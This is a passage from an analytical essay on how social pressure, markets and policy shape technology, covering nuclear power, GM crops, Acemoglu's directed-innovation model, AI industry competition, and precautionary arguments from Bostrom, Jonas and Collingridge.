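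The comparison with a child still partly holds, since children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. The doubts about nanotechnology have held up better, and nobody has built a nanomachine that can copy itself in the wild. But the reply was reassuring in large part because it placed dangerous machines many decades away, which would give legislatures and protest movements decades to respond. That reassurance no longer applies to AI, and the argument now depends on how quickly and how well society pushes back.

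### Reactors and crops

Brown and Duguid's main historical example is civil nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light every home, and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive the family car. By their account, experts were still predicting in 1974 that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. (A better-known forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission was about 1,000.) When Brown and Duguid wrote, the country had about 100.

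Explanations for the slowdown in reactor building include not only protest and regulation but also unforeseen engineering problems, tight budgets, and coal and gas producers who had their own reasons to want fewer reactors. The share caused by protest is hard to estimate. American utilities were cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because building costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Stricter regulation was one reason for the higher costs, so the economic and social explanations overlap.

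Genetically modified crops are a clearer example. In the late 1990s the companies selling them seemed to face no obstacles. Within a couple of years, European groups had raised legal and political barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended its research on seeds that would grow into sterile plants. Such seeds would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year.

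American regulators had approved StarLink maize only as animal feed because they could not rule out that it would cause allergies in people. In September 2000 a laboratory paid by a coalition of campaign groups found it in taco shells. Recalls followed, and buyers turned away whole carloads of grain. Brown and Duguid report that StarLink's owner, Aventis CropScience, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, and that dealing with the contamination was costing the company hundreds of millions.

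A bill that large would get any firm's attention. But the campaigners had something to expose only because a safeguard, the feed-only approval, already existed. The harm was also probably small, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. Social pressure can therefore make a firm pay many times the cost of a small harm.

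Social pressure changed where farmers grew genetically modified crops and which traits companies sold, but it did not stop the technology. In 2001 a supporter of the technology told the New York Times that food biotechnology was dead, yet ISAAA, a group that promotes and tracks these crops, counted 44 million hectares of them worldwide in 2000 and 190 million in 2019. Europe still grows very few, and sterile seeds never reached the market.

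Whether that was a good outcome depends on the standard. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies found no persuasive evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than other food, so Europe's resistance seems to have done little for health. The campaign against sterile seeds is easier to defend, because it was meant to keep poor farmers from depending on a few seed companies.

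### The deaths that nobody protested about

Germany offers a better test of whether strong social pressure leads to good results, because economists have tried to measure its effects there. Germans had protested against nuclear plants since the 1970s. A government that included the Green Party agreed around 2000 to phase them out, and Angela Merkel's government later postponed the deadline. In the days and weeks after the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011, about 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany. The government took eight older reactors offline almost at once, and by May it had decided to close all seventeen by 2022.

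Social pressure rarely works as quickly or effectively as it did here. *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the effect of the closures. Simply comparing Germany before and after 2011 would be misleading, because the country was also building wind and solar power rapidly and fuel prices were changing. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha therefore used hourly records from 2010 to 2017 to train a statistical model that predicts each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the plant's characteristics. They ran the model twice for every hour, once with the reactors Germany had closed and once without them, and took the difference as their estimate.

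Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it from these deaths. They found that even the largest estimates of Germany's benefits from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far smaller.

These deaths come from a calculation, and nobody can identify the individuals who died. The total also depends on the value the researchers put on a life, which works out at nearly $8 million. The journal version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the toll may be below 1,100 as well. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that the extra coal burning persisted through 2019, even after allowing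 for faster investment in renewables.

If the first estimate is right, closing the reactors would save lives overall only if it prevented accidents that would have killed more than 1,100 people a year on average, or 11,000 a decade. A United Nations group estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and estimates for the whole of Europe run to tens of thousands. Even on the higher figures, the closed reactors would have had to cause an accident on the scale of Chernobyl every few decades. Halving the number of pollution deaths would not be enough to justify the policy. Someone could still defend it by arguing that an accident in a crowded country would be far worse than Chernobyl, or that a count of deaths leaves out the harm of abandoning a whole region, but they would need very pessimistic numbers.

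Yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes thinks one reason is that a nuclear accident is visible and memorable, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares this with transport in France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but cause less emotion than plane and train crashes, which are much rarer. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found the same tendency in *Rating the Risks* (1979), when they asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

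Slovic later argued that the public was not simply getting the numbers wrong, because people also care whether a risk is involuntary, whether anyone can control it and whether it could kill many people at once. That is a fair defence of taking catastrophes more seriously than their average death toll suggests. But a movement that responds to dread will still overlook harms that come slowly, in small amounts, to people who never learn what made them ill. Brown and Duguid treated the slowing of nuclear power as proof that society can restrain a technology. It is good proof of that, but in Germany people died as a result of the restraint.

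### Why societies push back

The idea that society pushes back against economic change is much older than the argument with Joy. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi described a "double movement". He argued that nineteenth-century governments deliberately created free markets in labour, land and money, and that people then, without any common plan, began to protect themselves from the results. Workers formed unions and won limits on factory hours, farmers demanded tariffs, and businessmen wanted central banks that could soften a crash. These groups often disagreed on other issues, and many did not oppose markets in general.

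Polanyi's work supports the view that social pressure will come, but offers little evidence that it will end well. He thought the conflict between markets and social protection helped bring down the world economy in the 1930s, and he saw fascism as one way societies tried to escape that conflict. He also thought the speed of a change could matter as much as its direction. English kings failed to stop landowners from enclosing common land in the sixteenth century, but he believed they slowed enclosure enough for country people to find other ways to live.

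Sociologists later applied a similar idea to the design of machines. In the 1980s, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle in work that opened the social-construction school. Young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, but many women and older people found it dangerous and could hardly ride it. Inventors tried many designs, and the low bicycle with two equal wheels and air-filled tyres prevailed only once enough groups had accepted it. Makers sold the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it started to win races.

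So the modern bicycle was not inevitable. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that studies like this one follow the groups whose wishes influenced a design and tend to overlook people who had no say in it. His objection applies to social pressure generally. Would-be cyclists could refuse to buy a high-wheeler, but the people who breathed the smoke from German coal plants had no comparable way to refuse it, and most of them did not know they had anything to object to.

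### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Brown and Duguid's reply ends by describing Joy as a self-unfulfilling prophet, someone whose warning may lead people to prevent what it predicts. If they were right, warnings helped prevent some of the many predicted disasters that never happened.

Brown and Duguid's own examples show how hard it is to tell whether a warning helped to prevent a disaster or was simply wrong. In the first version, one of their prophets is Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food. They wrote that by sounding the alarm he helped to prevent the future he feared. The second version presents him mainly as mistaken. His reasoning implied that population could grow 256-fold by 2000 while food grew ninefold, but population grew only sixfold and farming kept pace. They add that his argument gave governments an excuse to treat the poor harshly.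 Their new example of a self-unfulfilling prophet is Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and then warned about it.

The second version is closer to the truth about Malthus. Farmers did not plough the American prairies or buy fertiliser because they had read him. A warning has prevented a disaster only if the disaster was coming, someone acted because of the warning, and that action stopped it. Warnings about the Y2K computer bug clearly meet the second condition, since companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. It is less clear that they meet the other two, because some countries that spent little also had few problems. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have worked or it may have been a false alarm.

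A warning can turn out to be wrong because people acted on it. If a town's engineers warn nine times that the river will burst its banks, and each time the residents pile up sandbags and stay dry, a newcomer who counts no floods may decide that the engineers exaggerate. If enough residents agree with him, nobody will fill sandbags the tenth time, and the town will flood. Brown and Duguid wrote that society cannot ignore a warning just because earlier ones turned out to be wrong, and that it has to work to prove the new one wrong too. Anyone who cites their essay as a reason to relax has misread it. They hoped and believed that society would head off disaster, but they said this would take hard collective work and new institutions, like the many associations and laws that Americans created in the early twentieth century.

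A further problem with dangers that could kill everyone is that historians can only study the technologies humanity survived. Suppose a hundred worlds each invent ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 5% chance of ending the world that invents it. About 60 worlds will survive. If the chance is 20%, only about 11 will. In both cases, historians in every surviving world will see ten successes out of ten.

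Survival may still tell us something about risk. The safer worlds have more survivors, 60 against 11, so someone who starts out undecided between the two might take being alive as evidence, at odds of more than five to one, for the lower risk. Philosophers disagree about this step. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that our survival hides past risks from us and leads us to underestimate them, while Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. The disagreement matters only for harms that would leave nobody to record them. Societies survive leaks, explosions and poisonings, and the record of those contains plenty of failures. Near misses are also useful evidence, because people survive to record them.

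### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that social pressure can work inside an industry before any disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the Race to the Top. A company becomes known for a responsible practice, and talented people choose to work there partly because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and he writes that once a few have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can also copy safety techniques once a company publishes them.

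He compares this social pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand because many people exert it separately, often without noticing, and he thinks most observers underestimate it. He also concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that this one follows, that such a race could make the dangers of AI more acute.

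The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, and a company that keeps losing them has a reason to change. But the evidence is thin. It is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits if people believe him, and he doesn't name the practices or say how many rivals adopted them.

The pressure also depends on how much rivals would lose by not adopting a practice, which may have little to do with how much harm the practice would prevent. Suppose a company loses five researchers a year because it lacks some safety practice, and each is worth $4 million to it. It will adopt the practice if doing so costs less than $20 million a year. If the practice is a delay that would cost $500 million in sales, the company will not adopt it to keep five researchers, even if the delay would prevent a catastrophe.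 Companies will therefore probably copy cheap precautions quickly and expensive ones slowly or not at all.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry on his blog thezvi, likes the recruiting story but has doubts about it. An applicant who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring about it, so rivals could get a false idea of what recruits want. He also thinks the industry's best current practice is badly inadequate, in which case a race to match it won't make anyone safe. And a company has to stay near the front to pull others along, which encourages faster development of powerful systems. Amodei admits this last problem, saying that the race works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

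Unlike Smith's customers, who could taste the bread, recruits, customers and reporters mostly cannot see how carefully a company trains its models, so they have to rely on what it tells them. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model, since nobody outside the company had seen the original date. If outsiders reward such an announcement but cannot check it, a less scrupulous rival can win the same reward by announcing a delay and carrying on as before. Outside evaluators with real access to the company would help, and Amodei wants the law to require them.

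The media scholar Dave Karpf draws a different conclusion from the same competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation decides which uses are profitable. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the companies police themselves. Amodei partly shares that objection. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his essay sets out principles for a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic. Such a law would be less necessary if pressure from recruits, customers and reporters were enough to make those rivals follow Anthropic's lead.

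## The case that markets push innovation in the wrong direction

Researchers, like companies, tend to choose work that brings in money. Acemoglu tried to measure how far this moves them away from the research that would benefit people most. He rejects both the view that governments should fund science without directing it and the view that governments can innovate as well as private firms. He criticizes errors that have a known cause and that an outsider could measure without understanding the technology.

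### What makes a line of research pay

In his model, researchers choose between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric engines, or drugs that prevent a disease and drugs that treat it. The number of researchers is fixed, so when more of them work on one technology, fewer work on the other. Researchers choose whichever technology earns an inventor more.

A bigger market raises those earnings. Acemoglu cites his earlier work with Joshua Linn, which found that when the market for a type of drug grows by 1%, companies introduce about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type. During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut British mills off from southern cotton, and they turned to Indian cotton, which did not suit their spinning machines. Walker Hanlon found a burst of patents for spinning but not for weaving.

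Markets steer innovation toward the needs of people who can pay. Medical research follows the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Seed companies breed crops to resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries, though other regions have different pests. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimated that world farm output could be about 58% higher if crop research better served poorer countries' needs.

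Input prices also matter, as Hicks expected, but they can push research either way. When fuel became more expensive, carmakers patented more clean engines and fewer dirty ones. Yet after the Dust Bowl of the 1930s ruined American soils, plant breeders worked harder on the crops it had damaged most. The direction depends on how easily people can switch to a substitute. Electric engines can replace petrol ones, so expensive fuel drives researchers away from petrol. When nothing can easily replace a crop, scarcity makes improving it more valuable.

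A high markup also attracts researchers, because more of each sale is profit when a product's price is far above the cost of making one more unit. Bristol-Myers Squibb charged $120,000 for four doses of its melanoma drug Yervoy, which extended life by about four months. Patent law can have a similar effect. Showing that a drug prevents cancer takes much longer than showing that it helps people who are dying of it, so a preventive drug has fewer years of patent protection left when it reaches the market. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that this shifts research strongly toward late-stage cancer.

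### Where profit and benefit part

Let *n* be how advanced technology 2 is relative to technology 1 when the market decides, and let *n*\* be the ratio that would be best for society. The best ratio here is the one a planner would choose who could move researchers but could not change taxes or prices. Acemoglu derives this condition:

*n*\* / *n* = [ (μ₁ / μ₂) × (1 + μ₂) / (1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂) / (1 − τ₁) ] ^ ( σ / (1 − δσ) )

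Here μ is the markup, so 0.5 means a price 50% above cost. τ is the harm a technology does to outsiders, as a share of the value it adds. σ measures how easily the economy can switch between the workers who use each technology, and δ measures how much past advances in a technology make further advances in it easier. If the result is below 1, the market has put too much research into technology 2.

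In words, researchers work too much on a technology if its sellers keep more of each dollar of sales as profit, or if it does more harm that nobody pays for. For example, technology 2 could be cures and technology 1 prevention. Acemoglu estimates markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention, so 63 cents of every dollar spent on cures is profit, against 32 cents for prevention. In the model, a 1% improvement in either field is worth the same to society per dollar of sales, but it earns about twice as much profit in cures. The bracket is therefore about 0.5.

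The exponent determines how much this distorts research. In health care the exponent is about 1.2, so a bracket of 0.5 makes the best ratio about 0.43 of the market's. In energy the exponent is nearly 6, so harm equal to only 13% of a technology's value makes the bracket 0.87 and the best ratio 0.44 of the market's.

The exponent is large where people switch easily and where knowledge accumulates within a field, because errors then compound. Extra researchers improve the favoured technology, which makes the next improvement easier and attracts more researchers. If δσ is below 1, this process eventually stops, because the favoured technology's products become cheap and further progress pays less. If δσ is above 1, it continues until all research is in one technology.

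### Automation, health care and energy

| Technology that gets too much research | Source of the error | Best ratio as a share of the market's | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, compared with other technologies | Job losses cost workers 15% of pay | 0.82 | 1% |
| Automation, with a lower estimate of the harm | Job losses cost workers 7.5% of pay | 0.91 | 0.2% |
| Cures, compared with prevention | Higher markups on cures | 0.43 | 6% of health care consumption |
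| Cures, by a different measure | Fewer healthy years per dollar | 0.58 | 18% of health care consumption |
| Dirty energy, compared with clean | Climate damage to the United States | 0.44 | 3% |
| Dirty energy, counting everyone | Climate damage to the world | About 0 | Very large |

The automation figures rest on evidence that people who lose their jobs later earn about 15% less. Acemoglu treats this as how much more a job is worth to the worker than the next-best use of their time, and combines it with an estimate of how many jobs robots destroy. He studies how research responds to incentives by comparing patents across 66 countries that are ageing at different speeds, because a shortage of younger workers encourages automation. Other versions of the calculation put the best ratio as low as 0.34. The main estimate of the welfare loss is modest. The patent data end in 2015, so they are weak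 evidence about the effects of modern AI.

In health care, Acemoglu had no research data sorted into prevention and cure, so he used medical articles on 279 diseases to estimate how easily research shifts. But moving from malaria to diabetes may be quite different from moving from treating diabetes to preventing it. Some versions put the best ratio below 0.2. In a separate comparison of 71 medical technologies, a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cures. Acemoglu calls the resulting distortion even larger, but only the estimated welfare loss is larger, since 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.43.

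For energy, whose damage is counted matters more than the statistics. The calculation starts from an estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide, of which about $26 falls on the United States. If an American planner counts only domestic damage, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology is a little under half the market's. If the planner counts damage worldwide, research on fossil fuels should almost stop. The response to fuel prices is also uncertain. It is clear in data grouped into five-year periods, but in ten-year periods the estimate is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

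Acemoglu calls all these results suggestive, which seems right. The evidence that profit influences research is strong, and carbon dioxide clearly does unpriced harm, but the exact ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why a head start can last

Older climate models treated technology as given. Their usual recommendation, according to the review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), was a tax on greenhouse gases that rises over time. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) instead models researchers who choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines. In this model, each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, which is worth more if the machine is already good and widely used. Dirty technology starts ahead, so researchers keep improving it, and its lead grows until pollution passes a critical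 threshold.

In this model, a government can reverse this by taxing dirty production and paying for clean research. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, researchers will keep working on it without a subsidy, so the policy can end.

Delaying the push toward clean technology prolongs the slow growth that comes with it. Suppose dirty technology is twice as good as clean, researchers work on whichever is ahead, and a year of their work improves it by 5%. If the government moves them all to clean technology today, clean technology will catch up in about 14 years. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology will be more than three times as good, and catching up will take about 24 years, or 34 years including the wait. Growth is slow during the catch-up, so waiting postpones the slow period and also makes it about ten years longer.

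All this assumes that clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider realistic if people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. If they are weaker substitutes, a growing economy will keep demanding more dirty energy, so the policy has to be permanent. If people need to use the two together, only an end to growth will prevent disaster.

Acemoglu's later estimates cast doubt on whether a temporary policy would work. In the 2012 model, researchers learn only from earlier work on the same technology, which amounts to setting δ at 1. When he estimated δ from car patents, he got about 0.2, which puts δσ at roughly 0.5. With δσ below 1, research returns to the same balance from any starting point, so the effect of a temporary subsidy fades after it ends. The estimate may be too low, because comparing firms with their own averages over a few periods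 tends to understate how long effects last. But if it is roughly right, governments would have to keep a price on pollution permanently.

History supports both versions. The investment bank Lazard estimated that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 89% between 2009 and 2019, after Germany and other countries had subsidised panels while they were expensive. In many places, developers now build solar plants because they are cheap. But green patenting, which surged while gas was expensive, declined as gas became cheaper after American drilling companies learned to extract it from shale. A fuel shortage can push researchers toward clean energy without any policy, much as Simon would have expected, but in this case the ingenuity he admired produced more fossil fuel.

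The 2012 model also explains why a carbon tax is not enough by itself. A clean invention makes later ones easier, and its inventor earns nothing from that. A tax alone could make up for this only if it were higher than the damage from pollution justifies, so Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a lower tax with a research subsidy. The balance between the two depends on how long patents last, which is only one period in their model. *Induced Effect of Environmental Regulation on Green Innovation* cites a finding by Greaker and Heggedal that research subsidies work less well than carbon taxes when patents last a long time. An inventor with a long patent already collects more of the later gains.

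### A product its users would pay to abolish

The people who use a product can be worse off because it exists, even if each of them is right to use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) tested this with American college students and real money. The study asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate a social media account for four weeks while everybody else kept theirs. It also asked how much they would pay, or want to receive, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together.

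The average TikTok user wanted $59 to quit the platform while everyone else stayed, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone quit, including themselves, and Instagram users would have paid $10. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform did not exist.

The two answers together imply that the average user is $28 worse off than in a month when nobody uses TikTok. Being left out while others use it would make them $87 worse off, and joining in recovers $59 of that. The $59 alone would therefore give the false impression that TikTok makes students better off. Students who had no TikTok account would also have paid $67 for the others to leave.

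The experiment covered only students, on two platforms, for four weeks. People may enjoy a month's break from something they would miss after a year, and the estimates leave out performers and shopkeepers who earn a living on the platforms. About a third of TikTok users did not want it gone, and they would lose something if it were abolished. Still, the negative result held in the version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

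People's use of a product is therefore good evidence that it benefits them only when other people's use does not make going without it worse. That condition holds for painkillers but apparently not for TikTok. Some companies and students may adopt AI mainly because their rivals have. If so, adoption figures would overstate AI's benefits too, although the experiment did not test that.

Competition is also a poor remedy. Revenue from such a product pays for more engineers to improve it. A rival can offer a better app, but no company can get rid of the app for everyone because one customer would pay for that. A boycott has the same difficulty, because whoever leaves first is left out.

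### Steering AI toward workers

Most work on steering AI concerns jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz identify several features that help make an invention good for workers: it makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, the workers it affects are poorly paid, and labour is a large part of the cost of the goods involved. A tool that let care assistants do some of a nurse's work would probably do well on all of these, because care assistants are poorly paid and care takes a lot of labour.

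An alternative to steering is to tax the winners and give the money to everyone else. Suppose the economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages, and steering would raise wages by 5%, or 3, but reduce total output by 0.5. A tax-and-benefit system that wastes 30 cents for every dollar it delivers would lose 0.9 in giving workers the same 3, so steering would be better. If the system wasted only 10 cents per dollar, it would lose 0.3, and redistribution would be better.

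If machines reduce wages to 10 out of 100, the same 5% rise gives workers only 0.5 and still reduces output by 0.5. Even the wasteful system could give workers that amount with a loss of only 0.15. Steering therefore loses its advantage as labour becomes less valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering rise before this decline. That is probably because workers become poorer and need help more, while wages are still large enough for steering to provide it. As the value of labour keeps falling, Korinek and Stiglitz want steering to aim less at making workers productive and more at human well-being.

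The theory does not predict when an economy will reach the turning point. But if AI reduces the value of labour quickly, steering toward jobs may be useful only for a short time, and much of that time could pass while officials decide what to steer. Redistribution has the practical advantage that officials do not have to predict which tools will help workers.

### Governments make mistakes too

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies fully to an official choosing between research projects. Acemoglu accepts this, and cites research finding that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make firms more productive and that top-down incentives distorted the work of Chinese academics. The American Defense Department got better results when it invited open-ended proposals than when it specified the research itself. Some government efforts have succeeded, such as South Korea's support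 for heavy and chemical industries. The Economic Innovation Group credits the US government with a pivotal role in the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but points out that nobody reviewing those grants had to predict their effect on the demand for labour.

A government can also get the size of a correction wrong. If the lower estimate for automation is right, the best ratio is 0.91 times the market's. A government that acted on the higher estimate would push the ratio down to 0.82 times the market's, about as far below the best ratio as the market's is above it. After paying for the policy, society would be worse off than without it. There is more room for error with fossil fuels, because even a correction half the right size would be a clear improvement.

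An industry can also gain control of the policy that was meant to guide it, which is known as capture. Since 2005, American law has required fuel companies to use renewable fuel, most of which has been corn ethanol. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) that corn ethanol probably causes at least 24% more greenhouse gas emissions than petrol, counting the effects of ploughing up land to grow the corn. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory dispute this. Whether or not the estimate is right, the mandate has lasted partly because farm states profit from it. A tax on emissions would have rewarded ethanol only to the extent that it reduced emissions.

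Governments already influence the direction of research, so leaving policy alone doesn't avoid the problem. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimate that the effective American tax rate is more than 25% on labour and, after the 2017 tax cuts, about 5% on equipment and software. A firm may therefore replace a worker with software because it costs less after tax, even if it costs society more.

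### Correcting the price without choosing the technology

Many corrections don't require officials to choose a technology at all.

| Cause of the error | A possible correction | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | A tax on each tonne | The damage per tonne |
| Higher taxes on labour than on machines | Similar rates for both | What each now pays |
| Jobs worth more to workers than their next-best option | A subsidy for employing people | The size of the gap |
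| Higher profits on cures than on prevention | Payment for each healthy year gained | How well each treatment works |
| Inventions that help later inventors | A subsidy for a broad field of research | Which fields to include |
| A collective trap | A tax on use, or a rule for all users at once | The harm to people left out |
| Fads among researchers | No general price correction | Which neglected ideas would have worked |

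Pollution and unequal taxes are the easiest cases to correct. An official who sets a carbon tax has to estimate the damage from carbon dioxide, which is hard, but doesn't have to guess whether batteries will beat hydrogen. Equalising tax rates requires even less knowledge and removes a favour that an industry might lobby to keep.

Paying for healthy years is harder to arrange, because a health system has to wait a long time to learn how well prevention works. Research subsidies require somebody to decide what qualifies, such as whether nuclear power counts as clean. In the conversation that Ditta summarises, Acemoglu wanted these subsidies to reach new firms as well as established ones, and labour leaders and consumer advocates to have a say alongside business leaders and scientists. That might make capture less likely, though organised workers can lobby for their own interests too.

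A small tax on social media might change very little, because the average TikTok user would rather give up $59 than quit while others stay. A rule that applies to everyone at once, such as a ban on phones in a school, avoids this problem. Acemoglu gave social media as an example of where strict rules may be needed, if the evidence continues to show that it harms children.

Fads are the hardest distortion to identify, and they are central to Acemoglu's complaint that AI researchers aim too much at matching human performance. But he says it is difficult to determine objectively whether an untried approach would do better, or whether enthusiasm for a popular one is a fad, so he left this distortion out of his estimates. Someone can therefore accept his whole model, support equal taxes on wages and software, and still doubt that any official knows which AI research to fund.

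## The case for safeguards before harm is seen

A government can tax pollution only after somebody has noticed it and estimated the damage. Some philosophers and policy writers want safeguards before then, and most start by arguing that a good record so far is no reason to relax.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He was responding to what he called the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution and then human culture have produced ever more complex and worthwhile forms of life without anyone directing them, they will probably continue to do so. Bostrom replied that this progress may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, the conditions behind it may not last.

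He described two futures in which development continues but everything people care about disappears. In one, people have copied their minds onto computers and replace their mental skills, one by one, with standard software that works better. They may end up as collections of efficient modules that experience nothing. In the other, minds stay conscious but competition drives out art, jokes, play and friendship, because a mind that does nothing but work can earn more and make more copies of itself.

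Even a tiny advantage in growth can change the makeup of a population. Suppose one mind in a hundred does nothing but work, and the number of such minds grows by 10% a month while the number of other minds grows by 9%. After about 42 years, the minds that only work will make up half the population. This can happen even if nobody wants it, and total output rises throughout.

Bostrom thought the remedy might have to be global, because a country that taxed the joyless workers to support everyone else would lose ground to countries that didn't. The scenario is very speculative, since nobody can copy a mind and competition might weaken. It shows that progress isn't guaranteed, but gives no reason to expect it to stop.

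### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom thought was mostly luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. If running a current through some metal between two sheets of glass could set off a nuclear explosion, a few angry people could have destroyed any city.

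Bostrom hypothesized, but did not claim to have proved, that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes three default conditions: states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to do the worst.

Suppose people have drawn a thousand balls from the urn without a black one. If the next balls are like the earlier ones, and someone started with no idea what share of the urn was black, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that the next ball is black at about 1 in 1,000. But the chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand is about 50%. Someone who began by thinking black balls were extremely rare would get a much lower figure. So the record is much less reassuring about a long series of inventions than about the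 next one.

Amodei rejects a similar picture of AI, in which building it means "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the danger depends on how people build and govern the technology. Bostrom could agree, because his black balls are fatal only if nobody changes the default. The harder problem is that changing the default might involve measures like one of his examples, constant surveillance of everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. He recognised that a tyrant could use such a system to stay in power, so a precaution can be very hard to undo too.

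### How much precaution

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology called for a new ethics. Older moral rules mostly concerned people who lived near each other at the same time, but technology now affects people not yet born, who cannot bargain, vote or sue. Jonas held that people must act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuinely human life. He therefore wanted decision-makers to give forecasts of disaster more weight than those of great benefits. He reasoned that people may gamble only with what is theirs, and that humanity's existence doesn't belong to any one generation.

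Jonas's argument is a good reason not to treat extinction as an ordinary loss. But it is incomplete as a working rule. Someone can forecast disaster from almost any technology, or from giving one up, so readers still have to decide which forecasts deserve attention.

The precautionary principle turned similar ideas into policy. Governments agreed to a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, sets out a stronger form that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. If scientists suspect but have not established that a pesticide kills bees, the weak form allows a government to restrict it, while the strong form requires the maker to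 show that it is safe enough before selling it.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is hard to object to, but it leaves most of the decision open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form, taken literally, forbids everything, including doing nothing. Banning a pesticide may reduce harvests, and Germany's nuclear phase-out, intended to prevent accidents, led to more deaths from coal smoke. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if nobody can estimate the probabilities, people would lose little by giving up the possible gains, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes.

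Supporters and opponents of slowing AI disagree mainly about its benefits. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he expects AI to bring enormous advances in medicine. Someone who expects less from AI, or who thinks those advances can wait, will find Gardiner's principle easier to apply.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why safeguards so often come at the wrong time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Regulators could have redesigned road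 transport cheaply then, but they would have done it to reduce dust.

Collingridge's dilemma is as much an argument against early regulation as for it, though many people cite it in support. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies they could correct later, with small units and short building times, and to keep alternatives available. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

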